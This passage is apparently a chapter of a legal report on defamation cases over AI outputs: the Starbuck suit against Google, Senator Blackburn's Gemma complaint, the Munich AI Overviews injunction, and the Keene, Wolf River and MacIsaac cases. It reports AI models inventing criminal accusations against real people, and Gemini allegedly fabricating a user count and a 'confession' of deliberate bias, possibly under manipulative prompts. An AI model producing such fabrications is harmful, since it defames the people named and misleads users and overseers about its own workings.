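The complaint describes two people who approached Starbuck in 2025. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes. A member had pulled up a Google AI biography of him, and the woman asked whether "all those women" had really accused him. The other was a stranger who believed, from something he had read on Google AI, that Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. The complaint also mentions Starbuck's children and colleagues. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to name these readers yet. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the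 hearing that the two strangers would eventually have to be identified and questioned, and that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

Adams relied on a further allegation, that Google's AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, to connect the 22 outputs with actual readers. She reasoned that if so many people received some falsehood about him, one could infer that some of them received those in the 22 outputs. This is the weakest step in her reasoning on publication, because the number came from Gemini.

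Google relied on the Georgia ruling against Mark Walters, from which it drew two tests: whether a reasonable reader could have been misled, and whether the actual reader believed the statement. Adams answered that Delaware does not require the second, because it is enough that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory. The first test depends on the circumstances. The Georgia judge had evidence of them, including the disclaimers the reader saw, but Adams had only a complaint, which didn't mention disclaimers. She declined to accept Google's account of its warnings without evidence of what they said and who saw them.

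Google can raise its argument about the disclaimers again once there is evidence. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Parvini when the Meta suit began that tech companies can't avoid defamation "just by slapping a disclaimer on", though he accepts that a warning can make a statement sound less like an assertion. A warning would probably help Google more in the case of a user who was testing the model than in the case of the mothers' group.

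Google also argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage. It wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where he lives and where courts do not presume damage from an accusation of crime. Adams found that she didn't need to choose between the two states' laws, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as damage and Starbuck describes fearing an attack on his family. His claim could therefore survive without proof that his reputation suffered. Proving what caused the distress may be harder, since he says in the complaint that he faced death threats over his activism "even without Google's defamation".

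Adams did not have to decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. The opinion also leaves open whether Section 230 applies, because none of Google's three arguments relied on it.

### Who at Google has to have known

Both sides accepted, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. When the defendant is an institution, Delaware courts require that this state of mind be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, who at a newspaper are usually the reporter and the editor. It isn't enough that someone else in the organization had the correct facts on file.

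This rule fits a chatbot badly, because nobody at Google wrote the 22 outputs. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists a possible defence argument that hallucinations involve no human choice and so can never meet the standard. Starbuck's best answer is that, after his lawyers' letters arrived, people chose to keep offering the models without fixing the problem. Eugene Volokh supports this approach in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*. He argues that a company could be liable even under the actual malice standard if someone alerts it that its software regularly produces specific false statements and it doesn't take prompt, reasonable steps to stop them. James Keene, who is suing Google over its AI search summaries, also says he told the company about false claims before it repeated them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit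 Against Google* (2026).

Adams accepted that Starbuck might be able to prove that the letters identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people who police the models' outputs, and that those people could have acted but didn't. She didn't know whether this was true, because neither side had given her the letters. Walters, by contrast, had not warned OpenAI before he sued.

The timing of the two letters makes actual malice harder for Starbuck to prove. Both came before all 22 outputs, so they could have listed a falsehood only if Google's AI had already produced it. That is easy to imagine for the Capitol riot, which appears in the list four times, but the parking-lot shooting appears only once, two months after the second letter. If Google's models had never mentioned the shooting before, Starbuck would have to argue that a warning about some invented crimes also put Google on notice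 of others. That seems like common sense, since the fault is the same, but actual malice traditionally concerns the particular statement.

He also has to show that the right people knew. Google objected that the letters went to its legal department and not to its engineers. Adams replied that no binding decision required Starbuck to write to the engineers, and that lawyers may share responsibility for an AI system because running one is a team effort. But the engineers who could have changed the models may not have known about the letters if the lawyers never passed them on.

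Two other pieces of evidence are weaker. Adams was willing to consider the posts about Bard, because Google had merged it into Gemini and the two might share a "defamatory design". But those posts concerned an older system and different falsehoods. She also noted that courts have treated invented sources as evidence of actual malice. This makes sense for a human reporter, who knows when a source is invented, but a model can invent one without any employee knowing.

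### Gemini's statements about itself

Starbuck's most unusual evidence is text that Google's AI generated about itself. He alleges that in September 2025 Gemini produced a response attributing its falsehoods about him to "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disagree with. The alleged response also included a figure of 2,843,917 users and a claim that Google had ignored Gemini's own attempts to report the problem.

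A language model composes an answer from the numerical weights fixed by its training and the text supplied to it in the conversation, which can include hidden instructions from the company and results from tools such as web search. Neither would normally contain a record of other users' conversations. Google may well have such records, but Gemini would have needed access to them, and something would also have had to pick out the conversations that contained falsehoods about Starbuck. Without that access, a model can still make up a seven-digit number, just as it can make up a court record.

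A model can have somewhat better information about its own design. Its training text may include descriptions of similar models, and it may be able to describe habits it acquired in training. If Google had put an instruction to disparage Starbuck in the hidden text, Gemini could have repeated it. But a model can't read its own weights like a design document, and a habit of making false accusations would not show whether anybody intended it. Gemini's statements about the motives of Google's executives are therefore especially hard to believe.

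The complaint gives further reasons for doubt. In 2023 Bard told Starbuck that Google had apologised to him, which he says never happened. The complaint also presents the user figure as correct on 22 October, the day he filed, but lists the answer containing it among outputs from September. His other evidence of bias is weak. Bard produced arguments for executing him but refused to produce them for "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and one comparison cannot show that Google designed its model to treat them differently.

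Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe both that its AI routinely made false statements about him and that this particular answer was true. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the supposed admission. Adams replied that rejecting the user figure would mean inferring that the AI never gave true answers. This is not quite right, since one can distrust an unreliable source without assuming it is always wrong. But the Delaware standard made her conclusion easier to defend. With no evidence about what Google's AI could do, she thought it possible that the AI tracked its users and could examine its own programming. She called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the parties had gathered evidence.

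Volokh had taken a different view when Starbuck sued. In *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), he called the supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubted that they were evidence of anything. He thought the notices to Google's human staff might be enough to show actual malice, provided the outputs had reached people who might have been deceived. Separating the notices from the admissions seems the better approach, because relying on the notices doesn't require anyone to trust Gemini.

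Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute also focuses on the "sensational" theory. His article, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), has a subtitle about what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". Volokh and Jane Bambauer, a professor of law and journalism at the University of Florida, discuss the case more broadly in *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a podcast episode recorded six days after the ruling. The episode's description calls Delaware's pleading rules "unusually permissive" and raises the possibility of "a wave of costly litigation" against AI companies.

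Discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, could settle much of this. The full conversations would show what the user typed before Gemini produced the confession. Google's logs, if it kept them, could show who else asked about Starbuck, what they received and which warnings they saw. Training records and hidden instructions could show whether anyone had singled him out, and internal emails could show who read his lawyers' letters. Logs may be missing for copies of Gemma that other people ran on their own computers. The court appears to have published no further ruling in the case by early December 2026.

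### Senator Blackburn's complaint about Gemma

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, raised Starbuck's case at a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025. Gemma had also generated a claim that Blackburn had publicly defended him against an accusation of child rape. Markham Erickson, a Google vice-president, replied that hallucinations were a known problem that the company was working to reduce. The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Pichai about a second falsehood. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, Gemma had produced an account of non-consensual acts with a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate. There was no such accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma's links led to error pages or unrelated articles.

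Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try the model. It told Fortune (2025) that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and did not mean it to answer factual questions. According to Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, Google had seen reports of non-developers asking it such questions, and it kept the model available to developers.

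In a second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) rejected this response. She wrote that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that removing it from one website did not affect those copies. She also reported that Gemini did not make the accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google knew how to prevent such answers. A single question is weak evidence for that, and Gemini had allegedly been falsely accusing Starbuck of crimes only weeks earlier. But the comparison could help a plaintiff argue that Google had a safer design available.

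Blackburn also accused Google's models of a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". In her letters, she describes false accusations against herself and Starbuck but does not compare how often the models invent crimes about conservatives and about liberals. According to PPC Land, Google had cited an independent study that found its model the "least biased" when responding to Starbuck's suit.

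Neither letter identifies anyone who believed the story about the trooper, and Blackburn presented it as a failure of oversight, not a claim for damages. The OECD's incident monitor nevertheless lists it as *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (OECD, 2025), and the entry's AI-written summary mentions concerns about reputational harm.

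## False claims in Google's AI search summaries: the Munich, Keene and Wolf River cases

### How an AI Overview differs from links and chatbots

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that its Gemini model writes, above its ordinary search results. An AI Overview answers the query in new sentences instead of only linking to pages that other people wrote, with links beside the text so readers can check it.

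An AI search summary also reaches a different audience from a chatbot's answer. Frederick Riehl, who received ChatGPT's false answer about Mark Walters, had chosen to use a chatbot and knew from experience that it made things up. Someone who searches Google for a company may only want its phone number but gets the AI summary anyway. Many people search for the same names, so a plaintiff should find it easier to show that somebody else read the false claim.

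An AI overview can make false accusations even when it draws on real web pages. Suppose the shop owner had searched for Joan Tillery, the invented bookkeeper who testified against her employer. The links would have led to reports of the trial, any of which would have shown that she was a witness. An overview condenses those reports into a few lines and can wrongly attribute the employer's conviction to her. It can also merge pages about firms with similar names, as apparently happened to two publishers in Munich.

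### The Munich overviews

On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) barred Google from repeating a series of accusations against a publisher with 12 imprints and its subsidiary GeraMond. The publisher sells its books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. On 20 January, somebody had searched for the shop's name with the word *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested the word, so the searcher may not have suspected anything.

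The overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and changing names to avoid identification. It advised readers not to pay unjustified bills. Another search six days later produced a new accusation, that the shop billed people for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls they could not remember. Both overviews linked the shop to other companies, including Medienverlag 24. The publishers swore that they had no connection with these companies, and Google offered no evidence of one. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

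The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, Google was showing overviews with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

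### Whose statement the overview was

Under German case law, a search engine that only helps people find other people's pages has to act once someone alerts it to an obvious legal violation. The Federal Court of Justice explained in 2018 that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that search engines cannot check everything they list. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews because it was automatically displaying third parties' information, and the links made this clear to users.

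Munich Regional Court I disagreed and treated the overviews as Google's own statements. The overviews answered the question with a "yes", organised the material under headings that no source used, and added advice. Google alone had chosen to offer the AI and could influence its algorithms, so the court held it responsible for the results. The judges gave most weight to the overviews' claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection to Medienverlag 24.

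They also thought that the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people can navigate the internet using links alone. Google had said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but it produced no evidence. An older ruling on autocomplete did not help Google either, because a suggested search term is only a question, while an overview gives an answer.

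PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* also stresses the court's concern that victims would otherwise have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, they might have had no case against Google either, since establishing that two companies are unconnected takes some investigation.

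This argument is strong when the AI has invented a connection, but weaker when it accurately summarises a false page, because the victim can then sue the page's author. The court's ruling still partly covered such summaries. Google pointed to real customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The judges held that Google had made these complaints its own by rewriting them as statements of fact. They required Google to prove that the accusations were true, and held that anonymous reviews were not enough. An American plaintiff would usually have to prove that such statements were false.

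### Warnings and notice in Munich

Google told the court that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered that a false statement isn't lawful just because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its sources.

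The court did not rule on the effect of a prominent warning. The overviews carried an AI label, and a menu linked to more information about the source, but the court found that the text itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. Google could argue in another case that a clear warning beside the text makes a difference, though the court's reasoning about headlines suggests that it would be sceptical.

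Despite the phrase "directly liable", the judgment also doesn't settle whether Google must be told about a falsehood before it can be held liable. The court said one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after somebody complains. It didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the overviews with their sources. The ruling gives little guidance on a falsehood that Google first hears about when it is sued.

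### The limits of the Munich order and Google's appeal

The court issued a preliminary injunction, an urgent order based on provisional evidence such as sworn statements, but awarded no damages. German courts can order someone to stop making a false statement even if that person was not at fault, so the publishers, unlike an American plaintiff, didn't need to prove that Google had been careless. Each breach of the order can cost Google up to €250,000. Google said the text had already changed, but the judges pointed out that its algorithms might produce the accusations again.

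The judges refused two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other concerned a claim that the publishers sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts. The court said that neither overview contained this claim, which is puzzling because the first overview ended by warning of a "known scam" that did exactly that. Perhaps the judges read the warning as describing the scam and not the publishers.

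The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave its interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. The court also took into account that the opinion rested on false facts. The trade magazine Security Management overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found AI statements to have no free speech protection.

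Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google planned to appeal the ruling, which was not yet final. Google said it invests heavily in quality and that the vast majority of overviews are accurate. No decision on an appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes the ruling as the first in Germany to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory AI Overviews. A Hamburg court had earlier issued an order against Elon Musk's company xAI over false statements by its chatbot Grok, so the Munich ruling was not Germany's first over an AI system's false statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the ruling novel for its theory of liability, since the falsehood itself was ordinary.

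The publishers had to rely on general German law because the GDPR, which Arve Hjalmar Holmen used against OpenAI, protects only individuals. The EU's AI Act did not help them either. It lets people complain to a regulator, and the court found that it left existing legal remedies unchanged.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene was in prison for drug dealing when the FBI recruited him to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and draw out a confession, an episode dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google, citing Wikipedia, described him as "serving a life sentence without parole", and that it later added that he had murdered three women. According to his complaint, the Wikipedia article did not contain this. The model most likely attributed Hall's sentence to Keene.

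Keene sued in an Illinois state court, and the case moved to the federal court in Chicago in September 2025. Google asked the judge, Thomas Durkin, to dismiss it. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that in a January brief the company argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts. This is a stronger claim than Google made in Munich, where it said only that users knew they should check. The argument is also hard to reconcile with placing the summaries at the top of a search page, where people go to find facts.

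In September 2026 Durkin let part of the case continue. According to Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits, he found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and he could not resolve that dispute on a motion to dismiss. His ruling therefore leaves open whether a disclaimer would defeat Keene's claim if Google proves one appeared.

Google won on some points. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure on particular subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice. According to Keene's amended complaint, which omits the allegations connected with one exhibit, the court also dismissed that exhibit. A claim over a statement from 27 June 2025 remains.

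Keene filed the amended complaint on 14 October 2026. In it he says that he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. The complaint then lists statements from 2026:

- On 15 June an overview placed him in Butner, North Carolina, serving life without parole.
- On 8 July another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
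- On 27 September he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
- On 28 September an overview gave him a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy.

If these allegations are true, the first is by far the most useful to Keene. It repeats the claim about a life sentence that he had complained about a year earlier, and Hall's prison is in Butner. Like Robby Starbuck, Keene would still have to show that the right people at Google knew.

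The drug statements are weaker grounds for a defamation claim because Keene does have a drug conviction, and American courts disregard inaccuracies that leave the main point of a statement true. Keene denies being a kingpin, but the word might count as exaggeration. He also denies ever selling guns, and the weapons accusation is more serious because, he says, nobody ever charged him with a gun crime.

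Keene names people who he says saw the same or similar results. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his complaint but for "$250.000.000" in a later paragraph, which would be a hundred times as much if the full stops are meant to be commas. Google had not yet answered when Bot Mutiny published its report on 15 October. If the case reaches a jury, the parties expect the trial to last about a week, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025).

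### Wolf River Electric's lost contracts

Keene has not yet shown that he lost work because of the overviews. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, bases its case on lost business. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that when they asked why, former customers said they had learned from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. Its executives then searched themselves and found the false claim in Gemini's answers at the top of the page.

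The company sued Google in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. Four of its officers, who were named in some of the overviews, are also plaintiffs. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* explains that the complaint alleges that Google cited numerous sources for the accusation, but that none of them reported such a lawsuit.

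Wolf River's allegations about belief and damage are stronger than those of Walters or Starbuck. The company says that customers read the accusation, believed it and cancelled because of it. If a court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company will also have to prove only negligence to hold Google liable.

The evidence may still not be enough. Customers cancel solar contracts for many reasons, including price and financing, and some may find it easier to blame a search result. Wolf River will probably need customers to testify, and will have to separate the cancellations caused by the overview from those that would have happened anyway. Screenshots would help show what the customers read, since a later search can produce a different overview.

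No court has yet tested these claims. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, and in July Wolf River asked to return it to state court. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone wrote its overview of AI defamation cases. Under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, the damage to Wolf River's reputation would count as harm to property.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

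In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, confronted the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac with an AI Overview that described him as a sex offender, and cancelled his concert, according to the radio station 105.9 The Region. The overview allegedly listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child over the internet, and included a claim that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

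Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. The Canadian Press' *Alleged defamation Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac files lawsuit against Google* (2026) reports that he alleged not only defamation but also that the AI Overview had a defective design and that Google knew, or ought to have known, that it could return false information. This argument would have focused attention on how Google built the product, for example whether it checked that the articles concerned the right MacIsaac.

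No court considered it before MacIsaac discontinued the suit on 29 July 2026. The Canadian Press (2026) reported in August that neither side had immediately responded to its requests for comment. The discontinuance doesn't show whether Google paid him, Google corrected the summary or he gave up. The monitor entry, the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026), attributes reputational harm and economic loss to the overview, but this too is an interpretation of press coverage. The First Nation's apology does support his account that somebody believed the summary and acted on it.

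### Section 230 and AI Overviews

In the United States, Google might avoid liability altogether under Section 230. The statute prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) gives the standard example. If a search for someone's name leads to a libellous blog post, that person can sue the blogger but not Google. It is harder to determine who provided the information in a summary that Google's model wrote.

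The argument against Section 230 protection starts with the statute's definition of a content provider, which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. Google's model generates the words of an overview, so Google seems at least partly responsible for them. In Volokh and Bambauer's view, Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. In Wolf River's case, if no linked page mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general, it is hard to say who other than Google provided that information.

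Google's best reply would rely on another part of Section 230, which protects providers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". Summarising web pages is arguably a way of digesting them. In 2016, a federal appeals court protected Google over a misleading search result. Colin O'Kroley had found his name in a search excerpt right after the words "indecency with a child", because a legal digest had listed his unrelated case next to a criminal one. The court held that Google had not materially contributed to the content by automatically shortening it. Google could argue that an overview is a longer excerpt in different words, and that readers can follow its links to the original publishers.

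The O'Kroley decision gives Google limited help, because every word in that excerpt came from the digest. If an overview turned two neighbouring cases into the sentence "O'Kroley was convicted", the false claim would come from the overview itself. The reference to digesting content doesn't settle the matter either. It describes which services can claim protection, but the protection still covers only information that comes from someone else.

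Google's argument is most convincing when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a single page. If a blog called Tillery an embezzler and the overview paraphrased it, the accusation would have come from the blogger, and Tillery could sue the blogger. In MacIsaac's case, the articles may have been accurate about the other man, and only the overview would have been false. An American court could reasonably protect the paraphrase but not the mix-up, though it would then have to compare each overview with its sources, much as the Munich judges did.

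TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, written after the Munich ruling, notes that no US court had decided whether Section 230 protects a search company whose own AI creates a defamatory statement. It suggests that Wolf River's case may test that question. Starbuck's case has not, because none of Google's three grounds for dismissal relied on Section 230.
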